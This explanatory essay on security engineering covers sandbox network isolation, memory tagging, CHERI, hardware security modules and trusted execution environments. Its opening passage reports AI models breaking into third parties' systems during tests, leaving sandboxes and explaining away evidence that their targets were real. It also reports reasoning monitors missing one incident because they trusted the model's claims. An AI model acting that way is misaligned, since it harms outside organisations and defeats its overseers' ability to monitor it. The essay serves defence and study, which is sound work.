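In August Anthropic found another incident, which the original search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Meta and Google have since confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026).

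In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to behave as their developers intend), because Claude had reason to think the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault because they had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers replayed Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

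The company still believes that none of this would have happened if the environment had been isolated as intended. That is very plausible for these seven runs, since the models used an open connection and did not try to escape. It is less certain that Mythos 5 would have stayed inside a closed environment. In later simulations, some of which offered no solution within the rules, it was the most likely of the models tested to leave its sandbox or attack outsiders. It took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs of one exercise, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, when tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39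 per cent for Mythos 5.

A boundary with an open network can still protect its owner. Anthropic ran these tests on dedicated computers with no access to its sensitive systems or its customers' data, and that separation held. But the boundary did not protect third parties at the other end of the connection. Careful configuration also has limits, since OpenAI's environment was isolated and the models still found a new flaw in it.

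### Closing the open path

The most direct remedy is to deny network access by default, so that the host drops every connection from the agent's machine except those to approved destinations. The host has to enforce this from outside, because an agent with administrator rights can change any setting within its own machine. If an administrator forgets a rule, the agent's task fails and someone investigates, whereas a forgotten rule causes no visible problem when access is open by default. The January incident went unnoticed until August, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not detected the intrusions either.

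Approving a network destination for an agent usually lets the agent do everything the destination allows. Many agents need to download packages from PyPI, for example, but PyPI also accepts uploads. A company can instead keep its own copy of the necessary packages and give agents read-only access to it, so that they can install software without being able to publish it.

Credentials also need limits on how long they last and what they permit. A password that is valid for a year has on average six months left when somebody steals it, while a token that expires after 15 minutes has seven or eight minutes left. The shorter lifetime helps a great deal if the thief wants to use the token later. It helps less against an agent that is still running and can request the next token, and the runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A token's permissions therefore matter at least as much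 as its lifetime. Losing a token that can read one project's files is much less serious than losing one that opens a whole company account.

Keeping secrets out of the agent's machine is safer still. The security company's scanner installed and examined unknown packages, so it was certain to run malicious code eventually, yet it held credentials that gave access to other systems. A program outside the sandbox can hold the credentials instead and act as a broker, like Chrome's browser process, adding them only to requests that the rules permit. The agent can still misuse the credentials while it runs but cannot copy them, as with a key in an HSM.

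These settings are useful only if they are in force, and at Anthropic nobody had checked. The company told the model in its prompt that there was no internet access, but this was an assumption. A simple test would have exposed it. Before the agent starts, a separate program in the same position on the network tries to reach an outside address, and the run goes ahead only if the attempt fails. Repeating the test during the run catches later changes. Anthropic writes that careful validation of every path to the internet, along with live monitoring, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

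A lack of known incidents is a poor substitute for such a test. Six attacks in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, so a company could leave a similar gap open for thousands of runs without seeing an attack.

Monitoring also works better when it does not depend on the model's own account. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor treated the model's repeated assertions that it was in a simulation as true. Its monitors that block dangerous actions during a run reliably caught this behaviour. A plain log of network connections does not depend on the model's account either, and a connection from a supposedly isolated machine to a public address is evidence of a fault.

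Some work needs the live internet, so testing whether the sandbox is isolated doesn't help. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access when testing it in July. The malicious code and false identities that followed went through a connection that was working as intended. Preventing that would have required either narrower permissions, such as letting the model read public code without giving it an account that could submit code, or a person to approve each submission before it left the sandbox.

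## Memory protection built into the processor

Processors keep virtual machines apart using tables that divide memory into pages. These pages are large (16 kilobytes each on an iPhone), so the tables cannot catch a program that overruns a small array inside one of its own pages. Some newer processors check memory accesses much more finely, which helps most with old C code that nobody has proved memory-safe or rewritten in Rust. Memory-safety flaws stay in the code, but an attacker who triggers one usually only crashes the program.

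### Matching tags

In 2019 Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, published the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE). The processor stores a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15, for every 16 bytes of memory. When a program requests a block of memory, the allocator (the code that hands out memory) chooses a tag for the block and puts the same tag in the pointer, the value the program uses as the block's address. On each access the processor compares the pointer's tag with the memory's.

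Suppose a program requests 32 bytes to hold a name. The allocator assigns it a block at addresses 1600 to 1631 with tag 5. The next block, from 1632 to 1663, holds a payment record and has tag 9. The program then copies a 40-byte name from the internet into the first block without checking its length.

| Bytes of the name | Addresses | Pointer's tag | Memory's tag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
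| 1 to 32 | 1600 to 1631 | 5 | 5 | allowed |
| 33 to 40 | 1632 to 1639 | 5 | 9 | blocked |

The payment record is unharmed, and the operating system can end the program. Tags also catch use-after-free errors, in which a program returns a block of memory to the allocator but keeps using the old pointer. When the allocator reuses the block, it changes the block's tag, say from 5 to 12, so the old pointer's tag no longer matches.

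Memory tagging does not detect an overflow inside a single block, because the whole block has one tag. If a name and an account balance were fields of the same record, a long name could overwrite the balance undetected.

### Why Apple's design does not rest on chance

With 16 possible tags, a random pointer's tag matches a random block's tag about once in 16 tries. An attacker who could guess ten times would have about a 48 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (15/16)¹⁰). Each wrong guess crashes the program and leaves a record, which deters attackers, but some programs restart automatically and so allow another guess.

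Apple therefore combined tags with several other measures in Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains that the allocator gives neighbouring blocks different tags. The overflow in the example therefore fails every time instead of 15 times in 16.

The allocator also keeps different types of data on different pages. To exploit a memory flaw, an attacker usually needs two types to overlap, for example text that the attacker chose and a pointer that the program trusts. *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software* (2025) argues that with enough separate regions, attackers lose nearly all control over which data sit next to each other. This separation cannot protect small blocks of the same type that share a page, so Apple uses tags mainly for those. Limiting tags in this way reduces the number of tag checks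 and therefore the slowdown, which Apple calls minimal without giving a number.

The tags must stay secret, because an attacker who knows them does not have to guess. Processors run instructions ahead of time and discard any results they turn out not to need. A discarded access cannot crash the program, but it can affect timing, and researchers used this side channel to get around MTE on Google's Pixel phones. Apple designed its chips so that tag values cannot influence this early execution. It also rejected a mode of MTE that reports mismatches late, because an attacker could act before the report arrives.

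Apple's in-house attack team worked on the design of Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild six exploit chains that had worked against real Apple devices, and failed even when it substituted new flaws. Apple was judging its own product, so the result deserves some scepticism, but the team used real attacks and also tried recent flaws that it thought most likely to survive. MIE covers the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. Developers of other apps have to switch it on themselves.

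### The attack on an M5 Mac

Apple also built MIE into the M5, the chip in its latest MacBooks. In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public exploit that corrupts the macOS kernel's memory while MIE is switched on. The exploit gives an ordinary user account full administrative control.

A Calif researcher found the flaws on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. Mythos Preview helped throughout, including in finding the flaws. Calif writes that the model found them quickly because they belonged to known types, but that getting past MIE took human expertise. The researchers told MacRumors that Mythos could not have done it alone (*Apple Alerted to macOS Security Vulnerability Uncovered With AI Tool*, 2026). The team had already been studying how AI could help exploits survive memory tagging, so a newcomer would have needed more than a week. But Anthropic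 has since built models that are much better at developing exploits.

At first, Apple said only that it was reviewing the report. It fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6 on 27 July, almost three months after the exploit first worked, and Calif withheld the details until then. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026) credits Calif "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" with reporting one of the two flaws. It also credits four other people or teams with reporting the same flaw.

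Calif describes the exploit as data-only, meaning that it changes the values a program works with but does not redirect the program to other instructions. Since 2018 Apple's chips have had a separate defence against redirection, which signs certain pointers, but it does not detect data-only attacks. In general, if an attacker can change the kernel's record of who is an administrator, the kernel's own correct code will give the attacker administrator privileges.

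Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* identifies the two flaws as a type confusion, in which the kernel treats one kind of object as another, and a failure to clear memory, which reveals its earlier contents. Tags are best at catching overflows and use-after-free errors, and neither flaw is one of these. Both can occur through a pointer whose tag matches. MIE therefore protects against the most common ways of corrupting memory, but an attacker with the right flaws does not need to use them.

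The attack does not refute Apple's tests, because the attacker must already be able to run a program on the Mac, whereas the spyware chains Apple studied have to get into a phone first. Apple promised to make attacks much more expensive, not impossible, and Calif agrees that "MIE was never meant to be hacker-proof". But a week's work by a small team is cheap compared with the millions of dollars Apple says spyware chains cost, even allowing for the easier starting point.

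### Pointers that software cannot forge

The research institute SRI and the University of Cambridge have developed CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) over 15 years. It replaces the tag comparison with a rule that does not rely on chance, and applies the idea behind seL4's capabilities to individual pointers. A CHERI pointer has 128 bits instead of the usual 64. Half of them hold the address, and the rest record which range of memory the pointer can be used to access and which operations are allowed there, such as reading or writing. One further bit, stored where ordinary instructions cannot set it, marks the pointer as valid.

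If a pointer's stretch of memory starts at *b* and is *n* bytes long, a program may access *s* bytes at address *a* only if the pointer is valid, has the right permission, and satisfies

*b* ≤ *a* and *a* + *s* ≤ *b* + *n*

For the 32-byte name, *b* = 1600 and *n* = 32. The 33rd byte would go to *a* = 1632 with *s* = 1. The processor stops this write because *a* + *s* = 1633, which is greater than *b* + *n* = 1632. It would also stop an access to any other block of memory, however far away.

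A program can narrow a pointer's bounds but never widen them, and writing ordinary data over any part of a pointer clears the valid bit. An attacker who knows the whole layout of memory still cannot turn a number into a working pointer, and there are no secret tags to guess or leak.

The guarantee depends on privileged software setting the bounds correctly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, examined CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI, and counted 401 places where its kernel used a routine whose pointer covers all of the computer's physical memory. In 107 of these places, developers had narrowed the pointer to a single page. The guarantee also depends on the chip working correctly, and *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) notes that CHERI does not inherently protect against someone who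 physically disturbs the processor.

Use-after-free errors are harder to handle, because an old pointer still has valid bounds after the program frees the memory it points to. CHERI deals with them by revocation. The allocator holds freed blocks in quarantine, and the program can reuse them only after the system has searched memory for pointers to them and marked those pointers invalid.

### How many past flaws CHERI would stop

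Li and colleagues sorted 439 known flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels by what went wrong in memory.

| What went wrong | Flaws | Would CHERI block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside a block | 94 | yes |
| Use of an invalid pointer | 60 | yes |
| Use after free | 113 | only with revocation |
| Use of memory that nobody had cleared | 31 | no |
| Missing or wrong permission check | 36 | no |
| Other, such as endless loops and resource leaks | 105 | no |

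CHERI would block 61 per cent of the flaws with revocation and 35 per cent without it. The lower figure applies today because CheriBSD's kernel has no revocation. The researchers doubt whether revocation is practical in a kernel, because Linux allocates memory for every network packet and the searches would take a lot of processing time. On a subset of 234 Linux flaws, CHERI with revocation would block 70 per cent and Rust 84 per cent, but using Rust means rewriting the code.

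Other estimates are higher. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (2021), from the Cambridge group, found that CHERI would have substantially mitigated 73.8 per cent of past security advisories for a set of desktop software. UKRI (2025), the British research funding body, advertises that recompiling for CHERI would deal with 100 per cent of past memory-safety flaws, although the analyses it cites range from 70 to 100 per cent. Since about 70 per cent of all flaws are memory-safety flaws, that range is equivalent to 49 to 70 per cent of all flaws, which fits the kernel study fairly well.

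*Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025), a study of British defence teams that tried the technology, criticises CHERI for addressing by default only two of the ten most dangerous types of software weakness. Use-after-free errors topped the ranking it used, and CHERI stops them only with revocation. CHERIoT (2026), a project that adapts CHERI to small embedded devices, reviewed a later ranking, published in 2025 by the research organisation MITRE. The top three types on that list are mistakes in web applications and database queries, which seldom apply to embedded devices. CHERI does not automatically prevent the fourth, a missing permission check.

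A more direct test used flaws chosen by people who did not know about CHERI. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws, had put 14 memory flaws into nginx, a widely used web server. Davis (2026), in *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI*, reports that one was in a feature missing from FreeBSD and that CHERI mitigated the other 13. In ten cases, the program stopped. The other three were use-after-free errors. The team had to study the code to conclude that an attacker could not exploit them, and one still leaked some information. The CHERI team had not known about the contest's work on nginx either, which makes the test fairer, but the team judged the results itself.

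The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* describes an overflow that a language model discovered in 2026. CheriBSD contained the same faulty code, but the CHERI processor blocked the first step of the attack when a Cambridge researcher tried it. CHERI would be less certain to stop a pair of flaws like those on the M5 Mac. It does not prevent a program from revealing uncleared memory, though it does block a type confusion that passes off a number as a pointer.

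### Porting, speed and what is on sale

Most C code needs few changes, because the compiler inserts the new pointers. Davis reports that porting Chromium took about 18 staff-months and produced a nearly usable browser. Developers changed about 12,000 of its 27 million lines (0.045 per cent). The JavaScript engine needed changes to about 16,000 of its 2 million lines (0.8 per cent). Such engines often treat pointers as ordinary numbers. *Pitfalls in VM Implementation on CHERI* (Liu, Yamazaki and Ugawa, 2026) describes similar problems in porting the program that runs the Ruby language.

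The work on the FreeBSD kernel took seven months, and most device drivers needed only a few changed lines. *Biting the CHERI bullet* reports that most of the defence teams got their software working to some degree, but argues that the remaining work makes the promise of "minimal changes" contestable. It also predicts that revocation will break some programs that otherwise run.

How much CHERI slows a program depends largely on revocation. The processor checks bounds as part of each access, so the program needs no extra instructions for this. Pointers take up twice as much memory, which affects some programs far more than others. Revocation adds the searches and brief pauses while the system inspects each running thread. Chisnall (2026) writes in *CHERIoT-Kudu* that the first CHERIoT processor showed that CHERI adds little silicon to a small chip. This claim doesn't cover speed, and Chisnall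 works for SCI Semiconductor, which makes CHERI chips.

SCI's ICENI is a microcontroller, a small processor for sensors and industrial equipment. Its first chips were on a development board by March 2026, according to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), and CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Products* lists it as released. Electronics Media's *Astute Group Teams Up with SCI Semiconductor to Provide DARPA-Born CHERI Cybersecurity* reports a deal to distribute it worldwide. The other hardware on the Alliance's list is processor designs for chipmakers to license and boards for developers. These include Morello, a fast four-core prototype that Arm built in 2022.

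The list contains no phone, laptop or server. A paper for AsiaBSDCon (2026), a conference on FreeBSD and related systems, reports that several larger processors are nearly ready for manufacturing. Software support will take longer. The project described in CHERI Alliance's *New InnovateUK-funded project to merge CHERI support into FreeBSD* is aiming for the FreeBSD release planned for December 2027, and Davis schedules protection against use-after-free errors as the last stage of that work.

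## Hardware security modules and the keys they guard

Memory protection makes a computer harder to take over, but Calif's attack on the M5 Mac shows it can still happen. A hardware security module (HSM) is meant for that situation. An intruder who controls the computer can use the keys in the HSM but cannot copy them. The intruder who broke into the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011 needed only to use the keys.

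### What the device does and what a certificate covers

Suppose a company signs its software updates so that customers' computers can recognise genuine ones. The HSM generates the signing key internally from physical randomness. When an update is ready, the company's server identifies itself to the HSM and sends a fingerprint of the file, and the HSM returns a signature. The key never enters the server's memory, so no flaw in the server's software can reveal it. Backup copies leave the device only in encrypted form. If sensors detect someone opening the case, the device erases its keys.

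Certificate authorities, card networks and cloud companies all use HSMs. In *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022) also classify USB security keys and the iPhone component that limits PIN guesses as HSMs, because they work on the same principle.

Buyers usually look for a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic devices. Accredited laboratories test a device at one of four levels. At every level, the device must use approved algorithms, give correct answers on test inputs and test itself at startup. Level 2 adds seals that show tampering, level 3 adds circuits that erase the keys when someone opens the case, and level 4 adds protection against extreme temperatures and voltages.

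The certificate covers a particular version of the hardware and firmware. It does not cover the computers that send requests to the device, or whether those requests make sense. It is based on testing and document review, which cannot show that the firmware has no flaws.

### DigiNotar: using a key without taking it

DigiNotar was a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. Google's site proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to google.com. Browsers accept the statement if an authority they trust has signed it. Someone who obtains a false certificate for google.com and can intercept a person's traffic can therefore pose as Google and read that person's email.

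*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs the attack on DigiNotar. The intruder broke into the company's web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached its innermost network on 1 July. By 10 July, when the intruder issued the first false certificate, they had full control of the eight servers that managed certificates.

The HSM that held the signing keys was on the same network and did not release them unencrypted. A key also worked only while a PIN-protected smartcard was in the device, which should have limited the intruder to moments when staff were issuing certificates. But an authority also has to use the same keys to sign the lists it publishes of cancelled certificates. Six of the eight servers did this automatically, so their keys had to be active. The intruder only had to send requests to the HSM from a server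 it already accepted requests from.

The smartcards apparently did work where DigiNotar used them as intended. One server handled certificates for shop payments. Its card was reportedly in a vault throughout the break-in, and the server's log shows no activity during that time.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, 198 of which the intruder created in four hours on the evening of 10 July. One, for google.com, was used to attack roughly 300,000 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. Most of the damage came after the intruder had left. The last trace of the intruder's activity in DigiNotar's network dates from 24 July, but the interception of Google traffic continued through August, because a certificate stays valid until it expires or somebody cancels it.

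Cancelling the false certificates was difficult because nobody knew how many there were. The servers kept their logs on their own disks, where the intruder deleted records. Investigators found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. A record of when each smartcard had been in the HSM could have ruled out misuse of some keys, but DigiNotar had none. Although all the keys may still have been safe inside the HSM, Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, including the thousands of genuine ones.

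### Storm-0558: a key used from outside

In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, obtained a Microsoft signing key. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, a login server issues a token, which is a short signed statement of who the person is. The mail server checks the signature, so anyone with the signing key can write a token in anybody's name. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an American government inquiry, found that the group read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

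The key dated from 2016 and was for consumer accounts. A separate mistake in how Microsoft's software checked tokens made the key work for business and government accounts too. The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords and took ten days to discover that somebody else was signing tokens with its key.

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but never established how the group got the key. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realised that it had no dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. Its leading hypothesis remained that the key left the secure signing system through operational errors, and that the group used an engineer's account it had compromised in 2021 to reach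 the key. If so, an HSM that never exposed the key to the signing software would have prevented the theft.

The two cases show how an HSM limits what an intruder can do with a key. DigiNotar's intruder had to be inside the network to obtain each certificate, and could get no more after losing access. Storm-0558 could forge tokens on its own computers, without connecting to Microsoft's signing system, possibly two years after the theft. The forgeries left no trace in the system Microsoft used to issue its own tokens.

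Replacing the key on time would have helped as much as storing it better. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, a month before the intrusion into its corporate network began. But it replaced these keys by hand, and stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. The Board recommended automatic replacement, perhaps monthly, along with isolated key storage such as dedicated HSMs. It accepted that traditional HSMs may not be practical for the largest services, where it wanted the same isolation by other means.

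Microsoft has since done much of this. *Securing our future* (2024) reports that an HSM service now generates, stores and automatically replaces the keys that sign Microsoft's login tokens. A signing service still had permission to use the keys, as DigiNotar's servers had. *Securing our future* (2025) reports that Microsoft moved the signing service for consumer accounts into confidential virtual machines, which use a trusted execution environment, and began moving the one for business accounts. Microsoft says in a later update that the second move is about 95 per cent complete.

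### When the device itself is flawed

Both break-ins involved mistakes around the keys. Two flaws in chips from Infineon, a large German manufacturer, show that the device itself can also expose a key.

ROCA, disclosed in 2017, was a flaw in how Infineon's library generated keys for RSA encryption and signatures. An RSA public key contains the product *N* of two large secret primes, and anyone who can work out the primes has the private key. Finding large primes takes a small chip a long time, since it has to test many candidates. Infineon's library tested only candidates of a special form, which CRoCS's *Analysis and use of RSA keypair generation bias* (2020) gives as

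prime = *k* × *M* + (65537*ᵃ* mod *M*)

The CRoCS research group at Masaryk University in Brno helped discover the flaw. *M* is a fixed product of many small primes, and only *k* and *a* vary.

For a small example, let *M* = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Primes larger than 7 can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65537 leave only 12 of them. An attacker who knows the formula can ignore the other 36. The real *M* is enormous, and only a tiny fraction of the possible remainders are permitted.

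The formula also lets anyone identify a weak key from its public key alone. The primes 227 and 499 both fit the formula, with remainders 17 and 79. Their product, 113,273, leaves the remainder 83, which is also one of the 12. This always happens, because multiplying two powers of 65537 gives another power of 65537. An unrelated key would pass this test a quarter of the time with *M* = 210, but almost never with the real *M*.

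Recovering the private key took more work. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) explains that the name ROCA refers to Coppersmith's attack, a family of methods that use partial knowledge of a secret key to find the rest much faster than trying every possibility. The attacker didn't have to touch the chip or break into any computer, and needed only the public key and, according to KeyChest's *ROCA*, a low to medium computing budget for common key lengths.

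The flaw affected certified devices from 2012 onwards and went unnoticed for about five years. The researchers told Infineon about it on 1 February 2017, according to Qualys. The devices had passed both FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of today's standard, and Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. The weak keys encrypted and signed correctly, so testing whether a device gave the right answers would not reveal the flaw. An update could stop a device from making more weak keys, but owners still had to replace the existing ones. Estonia, whose identity cards used the chips, blocked the vulnerable cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new certificates. Officials said they had seen no identity theft.

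EUCLEAK, described by Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, is a side channel in Infineon's code for ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. To sign a message with fingerprint *h*, the chip picks a fresh secret number *k*, derives a public value *r* from it, and uses the private key *d* to compute

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) ÷ *k*

where all the arithmetic is on remainders modulo a fixed prime. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

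*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) ÷ *r*

The leak came from the division by *k*. The chip used Euclid's algorithm, a chain of divisions with remainder whose length depends on the numbers. Modulo 23, for example, dividing by 7 takes three steps and dividing by 14 takes five. Roche measured the chip's electromagnetic radiation during this calculation and extracted the secret key from a YubiKey, the most common brand of USB security key.

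NinjaLab, Roche's company, writes that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. That is a worse failure than ROCA, since these evaluations are supposed to include side-channel attacks. The practical danger was smaller. The attacker needed the device in hand and equipment worth €11,000, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* notes that an attacker might also need a user name, PIN or password to log in as the victim. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) lists older versions of the YubiHSM 2, a small HSM for servers, among the affected devices. The attack is repeatable. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes work at the security firm NCC Group to reproduce it for a client, and confirms that newer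 YubiKeys are not vulnerable.

An AI attacker working over the internet could have used ROCA but not EUCLEAK. AI could still make both kinds of flaw easier to find, because models now do well at the slow analysis that uncovered them. Infineon's code was secret, but the researchers found ROCA by studying the keys its chips produced. For EUCLEAK, Roche worked out the signing code with the help of a more open device built on a similar chip.

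AI has already found faults in published chip designs, including the flaws in Caliptra that Anthropic reported this year. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a team of AI agents examined one module of an open Nvidia design for running neural networks. The agents found that the module did not check who was sending it commands, and wrote 31 test requests. In simulation, 30 reached the chip's internal units and the other went to an unused address. Whether this matters depends on which commands the rest of the chip lets through to the module. The module is not involved in storing keys, but an HSM's circuits are written in the same kind of language, so the method should work on them too.

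### Proving that a device reveals nothing extra

An HSM is a good candidate for proof because it does so little. Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich built Knox, a system for proving whole devices correct, including their processor, software and timing. One of their examples, with a specification short enough to read in a minute, stores a secret and releases it to anyone who enters the right PIN, but stops answering after ten wrong guesses in a row.

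The hard part is to state that the device reveals nothing else. Knox does this by comparing two set-ups. In the first, an attacker controls the wires of the real device, can send any signals at all, and reads every output on every tick of the device's clock. In the second, the attacker's wires lead to an emulator, a program that imitates the device but doesn't know the PIN or the secret. The emulator can only submit requests to the specification and see the official answers. The theorem is that

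real device ≈ specification + emulator

where ≈ means that no attacker can tell the two apart. If that is true, the wires of the real device cannot reveal anything that the official answers do not, because the emulator produces identical signals from those answers alone.

This theorem does not hold for a device that leaks secrets through timing. Suppose a device compares a six-digit PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong one. A guess with a correct first digit then takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker could find the digits one by one in at most 60 guesses, instead of trying up to a million PINs. The emulator receives only "incorrect PIN", so it cannot reproduce the delay, and the proof fails.

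The proof attempt also caught a bug in the team's own prototype that few testers would have looked for. The code was correct by ordinary standards and even handled power cuts properly. But the device took longer to record a wrong guess than to reset the count after a right one, so an attacker could have kept guessing indefinitely by cutting the power at the right moment.

Knox could not handle public-key signatures, the main job of most HSMs, because the calculations were too complicated to check in one piece. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues introduced Knox's successor, Parfait, which divides the proof into stages. They proved the same kind of theorem between each pair of neighbouring levels, from the specification through C and assembly code to the circuit, and showed that these theorems combine into one about the whole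 device. Dividing the proof also let them reuse existing work, such as the CompCert compiler and the verified cryptography in HACL*.

| Device | Specification | Software | Hardware description | Proof written by hand | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox, secret behind a PIN | 32 lines | 190 lines | 2,670 lines | 470 lines | under 4 hours |
| Knox, one-time login codes | 10 lines | 360 lines | 2,950 lines | 830 lines | under 1 hour |
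| Parfait, password protection | 30 lines | 1,000 lines | 13,500 lines | 510 lines | about 6 minutes |
| Parfait, ECDSA signatures | 40 lines | 2,300 lines | 13,500 lines | 810 lines | 80 hours |

The specifications in the table leave out the definitions of standard algorithms, and the Parfait proofs leave out the proofs the team took from HACL*. Even so, the proofs are tiny compared with seL4's 200,000 lines, mainly because automatic solvers did most of the proving. Once the tools existed, adding the password device took a developer two hours, and so did moving to a different processor.

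The signing device produces about one signature a second, compared with nearly 14 for the YubiHSM 2. The team attributes most of the gap to the CompCert compiler, whose output runs much more slowly than GCC's. The method also works only for simple processors, and some commercial HSMs use complex ones.

Parfait's proof would have failed on the Infineon division that Roche exploited, because it takes longer for some secret numbers than for others. Removing that difference would have closed this leak, but Parfait's threat model excludes electromagnetic radiation, so its theorem does not rule out every attack like Roche's. The proof does not address ROCA, the other Infineon flaw, because Parfait's signing device does not generate its own key. The owner's computer supplies the key at the start, and an intruder who already controls that computer can copy it. The original theorem also cannot describe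 a device that makes random choices. Zhao (2024), an MIT thesis, extended the definition to devices with their own source of randomness, which a verified device would need before it could safely generate its own keys.

### Rules for an intruder who can ask

The specification of Parfait's signing device lets the connected computer request a signature on any message. If DigiNotar had owned a verified device with that specification, the device would still have signed the false Google certificate. A device can resist an intruder who controls the computer only if its specification defines which requests to refuse.

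The easiest rule to state is a limit on the number of requests, such as Knox's ten guesses. With a random four-digit PIN, ten guesses succeed one time in a thousand, however fast or clever the attacker is. Such limits are therefore attractive against AI, whose main advantages are speed and persistence. For signatures, a limit of 20 certificates a day would have stopped DigiNotar's intruder early in that four-hour burst, and the refusals might have alerted staff nine days before they found the false certificates. But one false certificate for google.com was enough for the attack in Iran. Limits on quantity protect best when each signature can do only a little harm, as with small payments or tokens that soon expire.

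A daily limit also requires the device to track the date, and it can't rely on an intruder's computer for that. Knox's device for one-time login codes partly solves this problem. It takes the time from the computer but rejects any time earlier than the last one, and it can report the latest time it has received. If an intruder set the date to next year to collect future codes, the owner could check the device and find evidence of it. A device with a daily limit would need its own clock, because an intruder could otherwise get a fresh allowance by moving the date forward.

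Rules about what a key may be used for can be more precise. At DigiNotar, the keys had to be active so that the servers could sign cancellation lists. An HSM that could distinguish a list from a certificate might have signed lists automatically and required a smartcard for each certificate. The device would then have to read the document itself, because a fingerprint doesn't show what kind of document it represents, and code that reads complicated documents is a common source of flaws. Proof could help here, but it would require a longer specification. A simpler option is to limit each key to a narrow use. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended separate keys for each customer, so that one stolen or misused key exposes only one customer. It also described Amazon's system, in which each signature is valid for only one specific action.

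For rare and serious decisions, such as replacing the key that signs a company's software, the device can require approval from several people. Typically, five employees hold smartcards and any three must take part, so an intruder who controls every server still has to deceive or rob three people. The protection is weaker when one approval covers many signatures. DigiNotar's smartcards unlocked a key for as long as they stayed in the device, so one approval covered every request that followed. Requiring approval for each signature is safer but impractical when there are many requests. If an AI agent submits 500 requests a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, checking them takes more than four hours, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end.

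Approvers also have to know what they are approving. If they read the request on an ordinary computer screen, an intruder who controls that computer can show them a harmless payment while sending the HSM a different one, so three honest people may approve a theft. A trusted display solves this by putting a small screen and a button on the signing device itself, so the device shows the data it is about to sign. This works well for a payment, where the amount and recipient fit on a few lines, but badly for a software update, where the device can show only a version number and a fingerprint. The approvers then have to compare that fingerprint with one from a separate computer that built the same update, and they are safe only if the intruder does not control that computer as well.

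## Trusted execution environments in the cloud

An HSM can keep a key inside a small device because signing takes little computing. An AI model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, must be in a server's memory whenever the model runs, and that server often belongs to another company. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to keep the weights secret even from the server's owner. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke this protection many times, once with a device costing about $50 and several times with software alone.

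### From encrypted memory to a signed report

Intel's SGX protects one part of an application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so customers seldom have to rewrite their software to use them. Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protection to its H100 and later graphics processors, which do most of an AI model's calculations, and to the data passing between them and the main processor. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX after its next server chips and concentrate on TDX.

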